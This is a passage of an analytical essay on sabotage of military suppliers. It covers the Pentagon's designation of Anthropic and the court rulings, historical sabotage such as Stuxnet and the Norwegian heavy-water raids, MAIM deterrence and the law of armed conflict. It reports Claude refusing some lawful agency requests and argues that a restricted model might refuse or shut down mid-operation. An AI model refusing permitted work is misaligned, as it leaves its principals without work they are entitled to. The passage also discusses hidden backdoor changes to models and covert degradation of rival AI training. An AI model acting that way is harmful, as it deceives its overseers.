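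Lin later treated the second threat as evidence that Hegseth did not really consider Anthropic dangerous. It would be odd to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the armed forces, although the two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since relying on a distrusted supplier is most worrying when its product is essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave some up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under both laws, and Anthropic received them the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei and written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed him that they were "very close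 here" on a new contract.

### Which claims survived

Michael's assessment was a four-page memo dated 2 March, after both announcements. During the litigation, the government dropped its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude in the middle of a military operation.

| Claim about Anthropic | Reply or evidence | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| It could disable or change Claude during an operation | It has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the model does not change by itself | Michael repeated the claim on 17 March but left it out a week later; the government then dropped it |
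| It could deliver a new version with hidden changes | The Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it | The government's main argument; Lin rejected it as grounds for designation |
| It wanted to approve military decisions | It had offered exceptions to its limits, which officials would have to request by calling the company | The two sides describe the offer differently |
| An executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation | Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection | The record does not show what the executive asked, or why |
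| Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem | Both sides accept that it happened but dispute its importance |

The concern about hidden changes is technically sound. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such changes, but ordinary tests rarely find a backdoor. But the concern applies equally to every company that sells such models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company.

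### The ruling in California

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, not positions a supplier takes openly in contract talks. She reasoned that a company does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms.

She also found that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. Michael provided the risk assessment, although Pentagon rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Congress had passed an Act to impose a similarly broad restriction on users of Huawei equipment.

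On the constitutional claims, Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She cited Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not done enough to support it.

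Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to drop Claude through ordinary procurement, a right Anthropic had never disputed, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) to the D.C. Circuit.

### The ruling in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial risk to one company against the risk of judges managing the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation two to one.

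Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that FASCSA does not require a bad motive. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but finding that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic acknowledged that it trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, which the majority counted as manipulating the product's design. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, because its wording differs from FASCSA's.

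Lin focused on the two disputed prohibitions, which were contract terms, and found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems. The other court's majority focused on training, which affects what any version of Claude will agree to do. A model trained to be cautious about surveillance might refuse a lawful task close to the limit, even if the contract allowed it.

The courts' views on retaliation are harder to reconcile.

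| Question | Judge Lin, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes, under section 3252 | No, under FASCSA |
| Did the Pentagon justify rejecting lesser measures? | No, the record discusses none | Yes, it could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, and nothing was urgent enough to excuse that | Yes, a hearing afterwards was enough because the need was urgent |
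| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, they acted because contract talks had failed |

The majority reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy by Anthropic and had kept negotiating after the company published its views. Lin thought that officials were privately negotiating a deal while publicly punishing the company for its criticism. The timing cannot show whether officials were reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both.

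Hegseth had made his threat two days earlier and tied it to the contract terms, which supports the majority. But press coverage of the dispute had begun before that meeting, and the government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of the contract. Lin inferred that accepting the terms would not have spared the company. The memo's complaints about the press are also hard to explain if only the contract mattered.

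Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "otherwise manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously", meant deceptive or subversive manipulation. When a list of specific things ends with a general phrase, judges often read the phrase as covering only similar things. For example, a ban on "knives, guns or other weapons" would not usually cover a heavy book, although someone could hit a person with one.

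The majority has a good textual argument, since Congress chose broader words in 2018 than it had used for section 3252, and "extract data", another item in the FASCSA list, need not be malicious. But if "manipulate" covers any control over a product's design, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add almost nothing, because every manufacturer controls the design of what it sells. Henderson's reading better explains why Congress included them.

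### Open limits and hidden sabotage

Suppose Calder trains the Plover's model to detect vehicles but not people, says so in its contract and lets the army test it. The army can use a different drone or send a scout when it needs to find people. Suppose instead that Calder promises a model that detects people but secretly trains it to miss them near a certain building. The drone fails to report someone in both cases, but in the second the army sends troops past the building believing the drone has checked it.

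A declared limit can still be dangerous because nobody can list in advance every picture the first model will ignore. It might overlook a vehicle because people are standing in front of it. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of a restricted model shutting down unexpectedly and causing an operation to fail. At the hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, he stressed that the model was unpredictable, and Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

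A supplier's good motives do little to help an army whose equipment stops working. A supplier that trains the model also decides how the next version will behave, and the army may not find out until it needs the model. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product on which missions depend. There is also a democratic argument for this view, because voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive.

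This is a strong argument for refusing to rely on Claude, and nobody in the litigation disputes that the Pentagon may do so. It is a weaker argument for treating Anthropic as a sabotage risk. Anthropic stated its limits before the Pentagon signed the contract, and the Pentagon worked under them for a long time without recording a supply chain concern. A company planning to sabotage its customer would have had good reason to accept the new terms without objecting.

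The majority answered that stating the same security concerns in an ordinary contract termination would have harmed Anthropic's reputation just as much. It noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. But Lin had blocked the broadest measures in March, so the company's later growth is weak evidence that all the measures together would have done little harm. Anthropic had estimated that, if the restrictions stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in total in 2026.

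The majority's reading could also apply far beyond AI. National Law Review gives the example of a company that can cut off an online service when a customer doesn't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives the example of a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. Both examples come from law firms, and the court did not rule on either. An official would still have to find that the risk was significant and that exclusion was necessary, but those conditions offer limited protection if judges defer to officials on both. A company that fears designation may also keep quiet about a weakness in its product that the army would want to know about.

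The narrower reading also has a drawback, because FASCSA would no longer cover a sincere supplier whose restrictions actually endangered an operation. The Pentagon would have to rely on contract terms and ordinary procurement rules to keep that supplier's product out of other contractors' work. Lin pointed out that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms, but they exempt ready-made commercial products, which may matter for software.

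### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also objected to the majority's view that a hearing before the designation would have made no difference. That view is hard to test, since Hegseth had announced his decision before the formal process began.

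On 18 November the government replied that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026). Appeals courts seldom grant requests for rehearing by the full court. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear this case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, although the dissent and the disagreement with Lin also help Anthropic.

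The full court had not announced a decision by early December. Until it rules, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies may still use Claude, and contractors may still use it in unrelated business.

### Security rules for AI suppliers

Exclusion deals with one company at a time. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026, passed in December 2025, also directed the Pentagon to write security requirements for companies that develop, host or deploy advanced AI for it, whatever their politics or nationality. The requirements are meant to cover insider threats, tampering, poisoned data and model theft, and to build on existing schemes such as CMMC, whose independent assessments the Pentagon later suspended. The same act separately ordered the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, much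 as earlier laws had dealt with Kaspersky and Huawei.

Congress has also considered changing the power that Hegseth used. A defence spending bill would forbid designating a domestic company merely for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a July hearing before Lin. If Congress passed that language only for section 3252, the government could still use FASCSA for the same purpose. The Vanguard USA mentions a separate Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

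Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, has a broader test than section 3252. A minister can put a supplier on a debarment list because it threatens national security, without finding sabotage or malice, and can limit the ban to certain kinds of contract. But the minister must first investigate, notify the supplier and normally wait eight working days, during which the supplier can ask a court to suspend the decision. Anthropic had three days' warning of a possible designation and saw the Pentagon's reasons only after it had sued.

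## Whether sabotage weakens the side it targets

How much the Pentagon loses without Claude depends mainly on how good the replacement is, and the same is true of an army that loses a factory. Sabotage did damage in wartime Norway and at an Iranian nuclear plant, but production recovered in both places. Russia has kept making more drones despite Ukrainian strikes on its factories.

### Counting the missing drones

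A simple formula estimates how many drones an army goes without:

missing drones = (monthly output × months closed) − drones in stock − drones made elsewhere

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 drones a month and a fire closes it for two months, so 2,000 drones go unbuilt. Other plants make up 40 per cent of the lost output, or 800 drones, and the army has 600 in stock, which leaves it 600 short. These numbers are invented, and the table shows the example with other values.

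| What happens | Months closed | Stock | Share made elsewhere | Missing drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fire above | 2 | 600 | 40% | 600 |
| A worse fire, but other plants have spare capacity | 3 | 600 | 80% | 0 |
| A small fire when stock is low | 1 | 100 | 40% | 500 |
| A small fire, low stock and no other plant | 1 | 100 | None | 900 |

The longest closure causes no shortage, and the worst shortage comes from a one-month closure because nobody else makes that drone. The formula leaves out repair costs because a fire can destroy an expensive building without delaying any drones. If WB's forecast for the Polish army was right, the costly fire in Skarżysko delayed none.

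The most important supplier may be very small. Suppose Calder makes 1,000 Plovers a month and a fire destroys Tarn Mounts. Approving a different mount takes a year, and the camera company has enough mounts in stock for two months, so Calder loses ten months of output, or 10,000 drones. After using up its own stock of 600 drones, the army is 9,400 short. That is more than fifteen times the shortage from the two-month fire at the drone plant.

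A second fire soon after the first does more harm because the stock is gone. Another two-month closure would leave the army 1,200 drones short instead of 600. In peacetime, though, the plant may catch up by working overtime before the army needs the drones.

### What doubt costs

Tampering can take equipment out of use even if it still works. If an army finds one altered drone and has 10,000 of the same model, inspecting them all at two hours each takes 20,000 hours. Twenty technicians working eight hours a day could inspect 80 drones a day and finish in 125 working days, or about six months. If the army grounds every drone until someone has checked it, an average of 5,000 are out of use during that time, far more than the 600 missing after the fire.

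The attacker may have altered only one drone, or none if the army is reacting to a rumour. If Calder's records show that the suspect part went into only 500 drones, the inspection takes 1,000 hours. Without such records, the army has to choose between grounding the fleet and flying drones it doesn't trust. Hezbollah faced a similar choice about its other devices after the pager attacks.

### Heavy water in Norway

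During the Second World War, German physicists wanted heavy water for a nuclear reactor. Heavy water is a rare form of water that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. When the war began, the world's only producer was Norsk Hydro's plant near Rjukan in Norway, which made 20 litres a year, according to a 1942 German Army report translated in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). After Germany occupied Norway, production rose to about a tonne a year. A reactor needed four to five tonnes, according to *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998).

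All 39 British soldiers sent by the Allies died in the first attempt to sabotage the plant, in November 1942. In February 1943 nine Norwegian commandos destroyed the heavy water equipment and about 500 kilograms of heavy water without hurting anyone. The plant was running again by May, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017). Norsk Hydro's own account, *The heroes of Telemark*, says only that production restarted within six months.

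At a production rate of one tonne a year, a stoppage of three to six months would have reduced output by another 250 to 500 kilograms. The raid therefore deprived Germany of roughly 750 to 1,000 kilograms, which was nine months to a year of production but at most a quarter of what one reactor needed.

In November 1943, 140 American bombers attacked the site and killed 22 Norwegian civilians. Norsk Hydro describes the plant as totally destroyed, while the museum and Waltham report little damage to the heavy water equipment. Either way, Germany then gave up production there, apparently because it expected more attacks. The commando raid alone had not ended production. In February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the last of the heavy water to Germany, killing 14 Norwegians and four Germans.

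The sabotage of Germany's heavy water supply probably did not prevent a German victory, although Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* suggests that the months of delay may have done so. Germany had already dropped its attempt to build an atomic bomb in 1942, according to Gottstein's *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2016) and the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Only a small reactor project remained, which never had more than 70 scientists, and the loss of heavy water caused it serious difficulties.

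Germany could have avoided depending on one plant. The Army report said that new processes could make many times the Norwegian output in Germany, but Army Ordnance preferred Norway because it was cheaper. When Germany finally tried to build a plant at home, disputes with the chemical company I. G. Farben over prices and patents delayed it.

The museum cites Neal Bascomb, a historian of the raid, who says the Allies knew only that Germany wanted heavy water and that a reactor could use it. Given what they knew in 1943, risking nine men to delay a possible atomic bomb was reasonable, even though Germany no longer had a bomb project.

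### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that interfered with centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while hiding its presence from their operators. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant, where the number installed had peaked at 8,692. Up to a tenth of the centrifuges failed in an ordinary year, so Iran lost more than a normal year's worth in a few months. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought Stuxnet could explain the losses but could not rule out faulty parts.

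Yet Natanz produced low-enriched uranium faster after November 2009 than before. Much of the damaged equipment had been idle. In the worst-hit part of the plant, 12 of the 18 groups of centrifuges were receiving no uranium by that November. Iran later disconnected 11 groups and kept six enriching. The idle machines absorbed the loss, as the army's stock of drones did. But at least six of the 12 idle groups had been enriching in June, so Stuxnet may have reduced output before the machines broke.

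In 2012 the New York Times reported an internal American estimate that the sabotage had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, though it said some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, quoted by the Cato Institute, thought Stuxnet caused at best "a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the attack may have benefited Iran overall. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) reports her view that it revealed weaknesses Iran might otherwise have missed.

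Albright and his colleagues reassessed the effect in February 2011 and called it significant, according to Dawn. Iran Times reported that they also thought Iran might be running out of the means to build more centrifuges of that type, which would have made each loss more serious.

Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Stuxnet didn't stop the programme, but nobody knows how fast the stock would have grown without the attack. The American officials' estimate of an 18-month delay is hard to reconcile with rising output unless they had expected output to grow much faster.

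The doubt that followed may also have hurt Iran. In November 2010, after Stuxnet became public, international inspectors reported an unexplained halt to enrichment at Natanz. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet was responsible. One guess is that the operators stopped the machines to check them.

### Strikes on Russian drone plants

Ukraine has attacked Russian factories openly, with long-range drones, because it can't easily reach them any other way. The largest target is a factory in the Alabuga economic zone in Tatarstan, about 1,200 kilometres from Ukrainian positions. It makes Geran drones, which Russia developed from Iran's Shahed and which explode on impact. One recently recovered drone contained an advanced AI computing platform, according to Straight Arrow News' *Russia ramps up production on drones designed by Iran*.

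Ukraine says it first hit Alabuga in April 2024. More drones reached the area in April and June 2025, but Centrum.cz's *Rusko obehnalo továrnu na Gerany frontovou obranou* found no major documented damage. Russian production grew over the same period. The Moscow Times' *Russian Think Tank Reports Rapid Increase in Drone Production* (2025) cites a Kremlin-linked think tank's report that Russia made nearly 17 per cent more combat drones in May 2025 than in April. By October 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence put Russian output at about 10,000 drones a month.

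The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues that Ukrainian strikes on factories and their suppliers limited production, citing a drop in Russian long-range drone launches from August 2025. But launches also depend on stockpiles and tactics, and the drop didn't last. Russia launched a record 6,583 Shahed-type drones in April 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. Even so, Russia might have made more drones without the strikes.

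Alabuga makes 170 to 190 drones a day, according to estimates in a 2026 report by the Ukrainian agency UNIAN, citing The i Paper. A strike that closed the whole site for a month would therefore cut production by about 5,400 drones. Zoria (2026), in *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles*, mentions a Russian reserve of 6,000 drones. If that figure is correct, Russia could replace a month's lost production from stock, but would have little left to cover a second month.

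Closing the site would also be difficult. Marc De Vore of the University of St Andrews told The i Paper that workers assemble the drones using many separate fibreglass moulds, so there are few critical machines to destroy, and Ukraine would have to strike fairly regularly. Luke Coffey and Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, warn that if Alabuga is left alone, its drones will continue to overload Ukraine's air defences. Both views can be right, because the target is valuable but one successful strike would achieve little.

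Suppliers may be a better target. The Institute for the Study of War concluded that Russia can't maintain its pace of production without Chinese components, according to Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*. Ukraine cannot bomb factories in China, so De Vore suggests economic and diplomatic pressure on Beijing. Carbon fibre is made closer to the assembly lines. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents indicating that one plant in Tatarstan could raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78 per cent by 2029. An attack on it would limit future growth more than present output.

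Ukraine has also hit smaller plants. In June 2025 it struck VNIIR-Progress in Cheboksary, which makes antennas that help drones resist jamming, and the regional government said the plant had suspended production. In January 2026 it struck Atlant Aero in Taganrog, which makes drone components. Neither country has published figures for these plants' output before and after the strikes, so it is difficult to say whether hitting small electronics suppliers works better than hitting assembly halls.

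Russia has responded by fortifying Alabuga. Centrum.cz reports that the number of defended positions rose from 19 in February 2026 to 33 in October, with anti-aircraft missiles at many of the new ones. Russia is also building about 42,000 square metres of underground workshops, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga*. These defences make later strikes harder, but they also help Ukraine, because missiles guarding a factory in Tatarstan cannot protect Russian troops at the front.

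### When a delay is worth the risk

Supporters of sabotage often compare it with open war. American officials hoped that Stuxnet would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran, according to the New York Times. The Norwegian case also suggests that sabotage can kill fewer people than bombing. Leif Tronstad, the chemist who helped plan the commando raid, opposed bombing because it might kill people in Rjukan. The raid killed nobody, but the later American bombing did kill people, as he had feared.

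A delay is most useful if the attacker can do something with the time. Barzashka argued that a cyberattack might have gained valuable months if Iran had been about to make material for a bomb, but in 2009 it wasn't. Iran agreed in November 2013 to freeze parts of its programme temporarily. Stuxnet probably contributed little to that decision, since Iran had far more enriched uranium by then than before the attack, and sanctions were a more obvious source of pressure.

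Sabotage also did not prevent a later war. By May 2025, 83 groups of centrifuges were operating at the main Natanz plant, according to figures in the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. The next month, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Albright and Faragasso judged in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that the attacks set the programme back significantly. Stuxnet may have helped postpone those strikes, but diplomacy may have done so too.

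The target can also retaliate. After the raid in Norway, the Germans closed the Hardanger plateau for the rest of the war and burned and plundered its cabins, according to the CIA's *The Vemork Action*. In April 2021, another act of sabotage at Natanz destroyed or damaged thousands of centrifuges, according to one Iranian official. Iran then announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to weapons grade. The attack may have reduced the number of working centrifuges while making Iran more determined to use the rest provocatively.

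Retaliation is more dangerous when nobody is sure who was responsible. If a government identifies the attacker correctly 80 per cent of the time and retaliates after ten attacks, it will on average punish the wrong party twice. The Pardubice fire now looks like the work of sincere activists, so a hasty response against Russia could have started a crisis over something Russia had not done.

Sabotage through ordinary trade does longer-lasting harm to the state behind it, because buyers become wary of honest suppliers from the same country. The Swiss inquiry into Crypto AG left its members distrustful of foreign encryption in general. A state whose companies export a lot of electronics, chips or AI models therefore has more to lose from rigging a product than one whose companies export little.

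### Threats to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies these ideas to AI development. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

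Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals would have strong reasons to stop a state from building a superintelligence, because a state that controlled one could dominate them and a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. Rivals could start by spying on the project and secretly degrading its training, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or power supplies. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from racing ahead. To keep the threats under control, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make those centres more transparent.

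In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats the claim that states will forcibly stop their rivals as a forecast. That forecast could be right even if deterrence fails. States would then sabotage one another's projects and keep racing.

Whether the threat deters anyone depends on how likely the sabotage is to work and how much damage it would do. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and would lose 20 if a rival wrecked its data centres. If *q* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the expected gain from racing is 100 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q*, which is positive unless *q* is above about 83 per cent. If the sabotage would instead lead to a war in which the government lost 400, a chance of just over 20 per cent would be enough to deter it. But the attacker would suffer in that war too, which makes the threat less credible.

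Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess whether MAIM would produce stability in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND. Their main objection, which one of them later restated in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage to the other's projects without nuclear weapons. Evidence from earlier sabotage supports this objection. Germany lost about a year of heavy water production at most to the commandos in Norway, and an AI developer with saved copies of its model and several data centres could recover faster. Secretly corrupting the model might cause a longer delay, since the developer would have to work out which saved copies were clean.

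A state must also know when to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that deterrence requires a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that such progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that MAIM lacks the clear red line that helped nuclear deterrence to work. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, a new training run looks much like the last. In 1943 the Allies attacked a bomb project that Germany had already dropped, and a state that misjudged a rival's AI research could make a similar mistake at far greater risk.

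Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, as MAIM's proponents want. But if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM never reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. This is a fair warning if sabotage usually fails, but it goes too far as a general claim, because in the example above both sides could prefer to hold back if sabotage were likely enough to succeed.

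*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, the urge to sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and the right stabilising measures can turn it into deterrence. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates a new danger. It does less to meet RAND's objection, because explaining a threat clearly doesn't make it possible to carry out. A government that fears sabotage also has a reason to avoid transparency, because the information that would reassure a rival about a data centre could help that rival attack it.

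## When the law permits attacks on suppliers

In peacetime a state has almost no right to damage a factory in another country, whatever the factory makes. Once two states are fighting, each may destroy many of the other's arms suppliers, within limits that protect civilians. Bombing a rival's data centres, the last step in MAIM, would almost certainly be illegal in peacetime, but could be lawful in a war if the enemy's armed forces relied on them.

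### Sabotage in peacetime

A state that sends agents into another country to burn a warehouse or wreck a machine violates that country's sovereignty. If the damage is serious enough, the sabotage also breaks the ban on the use of force in article 2(4) of the UN Charter. The Charter sets no threshold, so lawyers compare the scale and effects of the sabotage with those of a plain use of force, such as a small air raid.

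In the closest precedent, attackers destroyed five oil storage tanks at the Nicaraguan port of Corinto in October 1983. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had paid the people who carried out this and similar attacks, and that its agents had helped plan and direct the raids. It held the United States responsible for an unlawful use of force. A state that hired people to destroy a drone plant would be in much the same position. A fire like the one in Skarżysko is a harder case, because it mainly damaged storage rooms and hurt nobody.

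Governments disagree more about computer sabotage. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force because it broke centrifuges, but there is no consensus on whether an intrusion that stops a plant for five weeks without breaking anything also counts. France has said that a cyber operation without physical effects may still be a use of force. Britain has argued since 2018 that a cyber operation does not break international law merely by infringing sovereignty.

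The victim must also show that a state was responsible. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its own officials, including intelligence officers, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Exploding Pagers and the Law* (Articles of War, 2024), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, notes that under these rules Israel would not have been responsible if factory workers who sympathised with it had rigged the Lebanese pagers on their own initiative.

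In *Nicaragua*, the court required a state to have "effective control" of a particular operation to be responsible for it. The United States had armed and trained the Contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for everything they did. By the same standard, a state that told "Joker" to arrange a fire in Gliwice would be responsible for the fire, while one that only gave money to a sympathetic protest group might not be responsible for the group's raids. The law on hired arsonists is therefore fairly clear, but proving who gave the instructions is difficult.

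A victim state may always respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, and it can demand compensation. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, France apologised to New Zealand and paid it $7 million. The victim may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation to the other state, such as suspending a trade agreement. These must be proportionate, must aim to make the other state stop or pay compensation, and must not involve force. If Poland proved that a foreign government had ordered the Skarżysko fire, it still could not burn down a factory in return. It could use force only in self-defence against an armed attack, which the court in *Nicaragua* limited to the gravest uses of force. A government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state generally breaks the law itself, even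 if the mistake was honest.

Suppliers in neutral countries keep this peacetime protection when other states go to war. Under a 1907 treaty, a neutral government need not stop private firms from selling arms to either side, and the warring states must respect its territory. Russia therefore has no right to attack a Munich drone maker that supplies Ukraine, and Ukraine has no right to attack a Chinese firm that supplies Alabuga. Lawyers dispute whether a government that sends weapons itself is still strictly neutral, but most agree that this alone does not make it a party to the war.

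### Which suppliers an enemy may attack

The law of armed conflict applies once states start fighting, and it binds both sides, whoever started the war. It lets them attack military objectives but not civilian objects. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it both makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law.

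| Place | Does it contribute to military action? | Would destroying it give a definite advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone assembly plant | Yes, it makes military equipment | Usually, even if stocks delay the effect |
| Chip factory with mostly civilian customers | Only if its chips actually go into military equipment | Doubtful if the army has a large stock or another supplier |
| Commercial data centre that hosts military software | Yes, while armed forces rely on it | Yes, but a small one if another site can take over at once |
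| Software firm's office | Perhaps, if staff there maintain systems in use | Often not, because the code and the staff can move |

Calder Aerial's plant would clearly be a lawful target in a war. Tarn Mounts would be one too, despite having only nine employees, because every Plover needs one of its mounts.

Whether the chip factory is a lawful target depends on more than its share of military customers. If it were the only source of the Plover's processor, an enemy could gain a real advantage by destroying it, even if Calder bought only one chip in a thousand. If dealers around the world stocked the same chip, the advantage would be hypothetical, which is not enough to justify an attack. The Pentagon's law of war manual also accepts attacks on industries that sustain a war economically, such as an oil industry whose exports pay for it. By that reasoning, a chip factory could be a target because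 of its export earnings. Most other states reject this argument, with good reason, since it would cover almost any profitable industry.

A contract with the armed forces does not make a company's buildings lawful targets. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* (2026) reports that Iranian state media threatened American companies including Microsoft, Apple, Palantir and Nvidia on 31 March 2026. But a sales office in Dubai does not contribute to military action just because its owner sells chips to the Pentagon.

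An office where engineers prepare the Plover's updates is harder to judge. If copies of the code are stored elsewhere and the staff can work from home, destroying the empty building achieves little. Striking while the engineers are inside might disrupt the updates more, but they are civilians, so the attacker cannot count their deaths as a military advantage.

### The data centres in the Gulf

Iran struck commercial data centres on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked it. Drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon confirmed the damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the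 first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centres. In July, Iranian state-linked media claimed that Iran had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). American or Israeli forces also reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran in March.

Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy forces. That purpose cannot justify them, because an attacker must establish how the enemy uses a building before bombing it. Iran's Revolutionary Guard gave a better reason for the Bahrain strike when it said that Amazon hosted American military work there. Amazon declined to comment, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* (Tom's Hardware).

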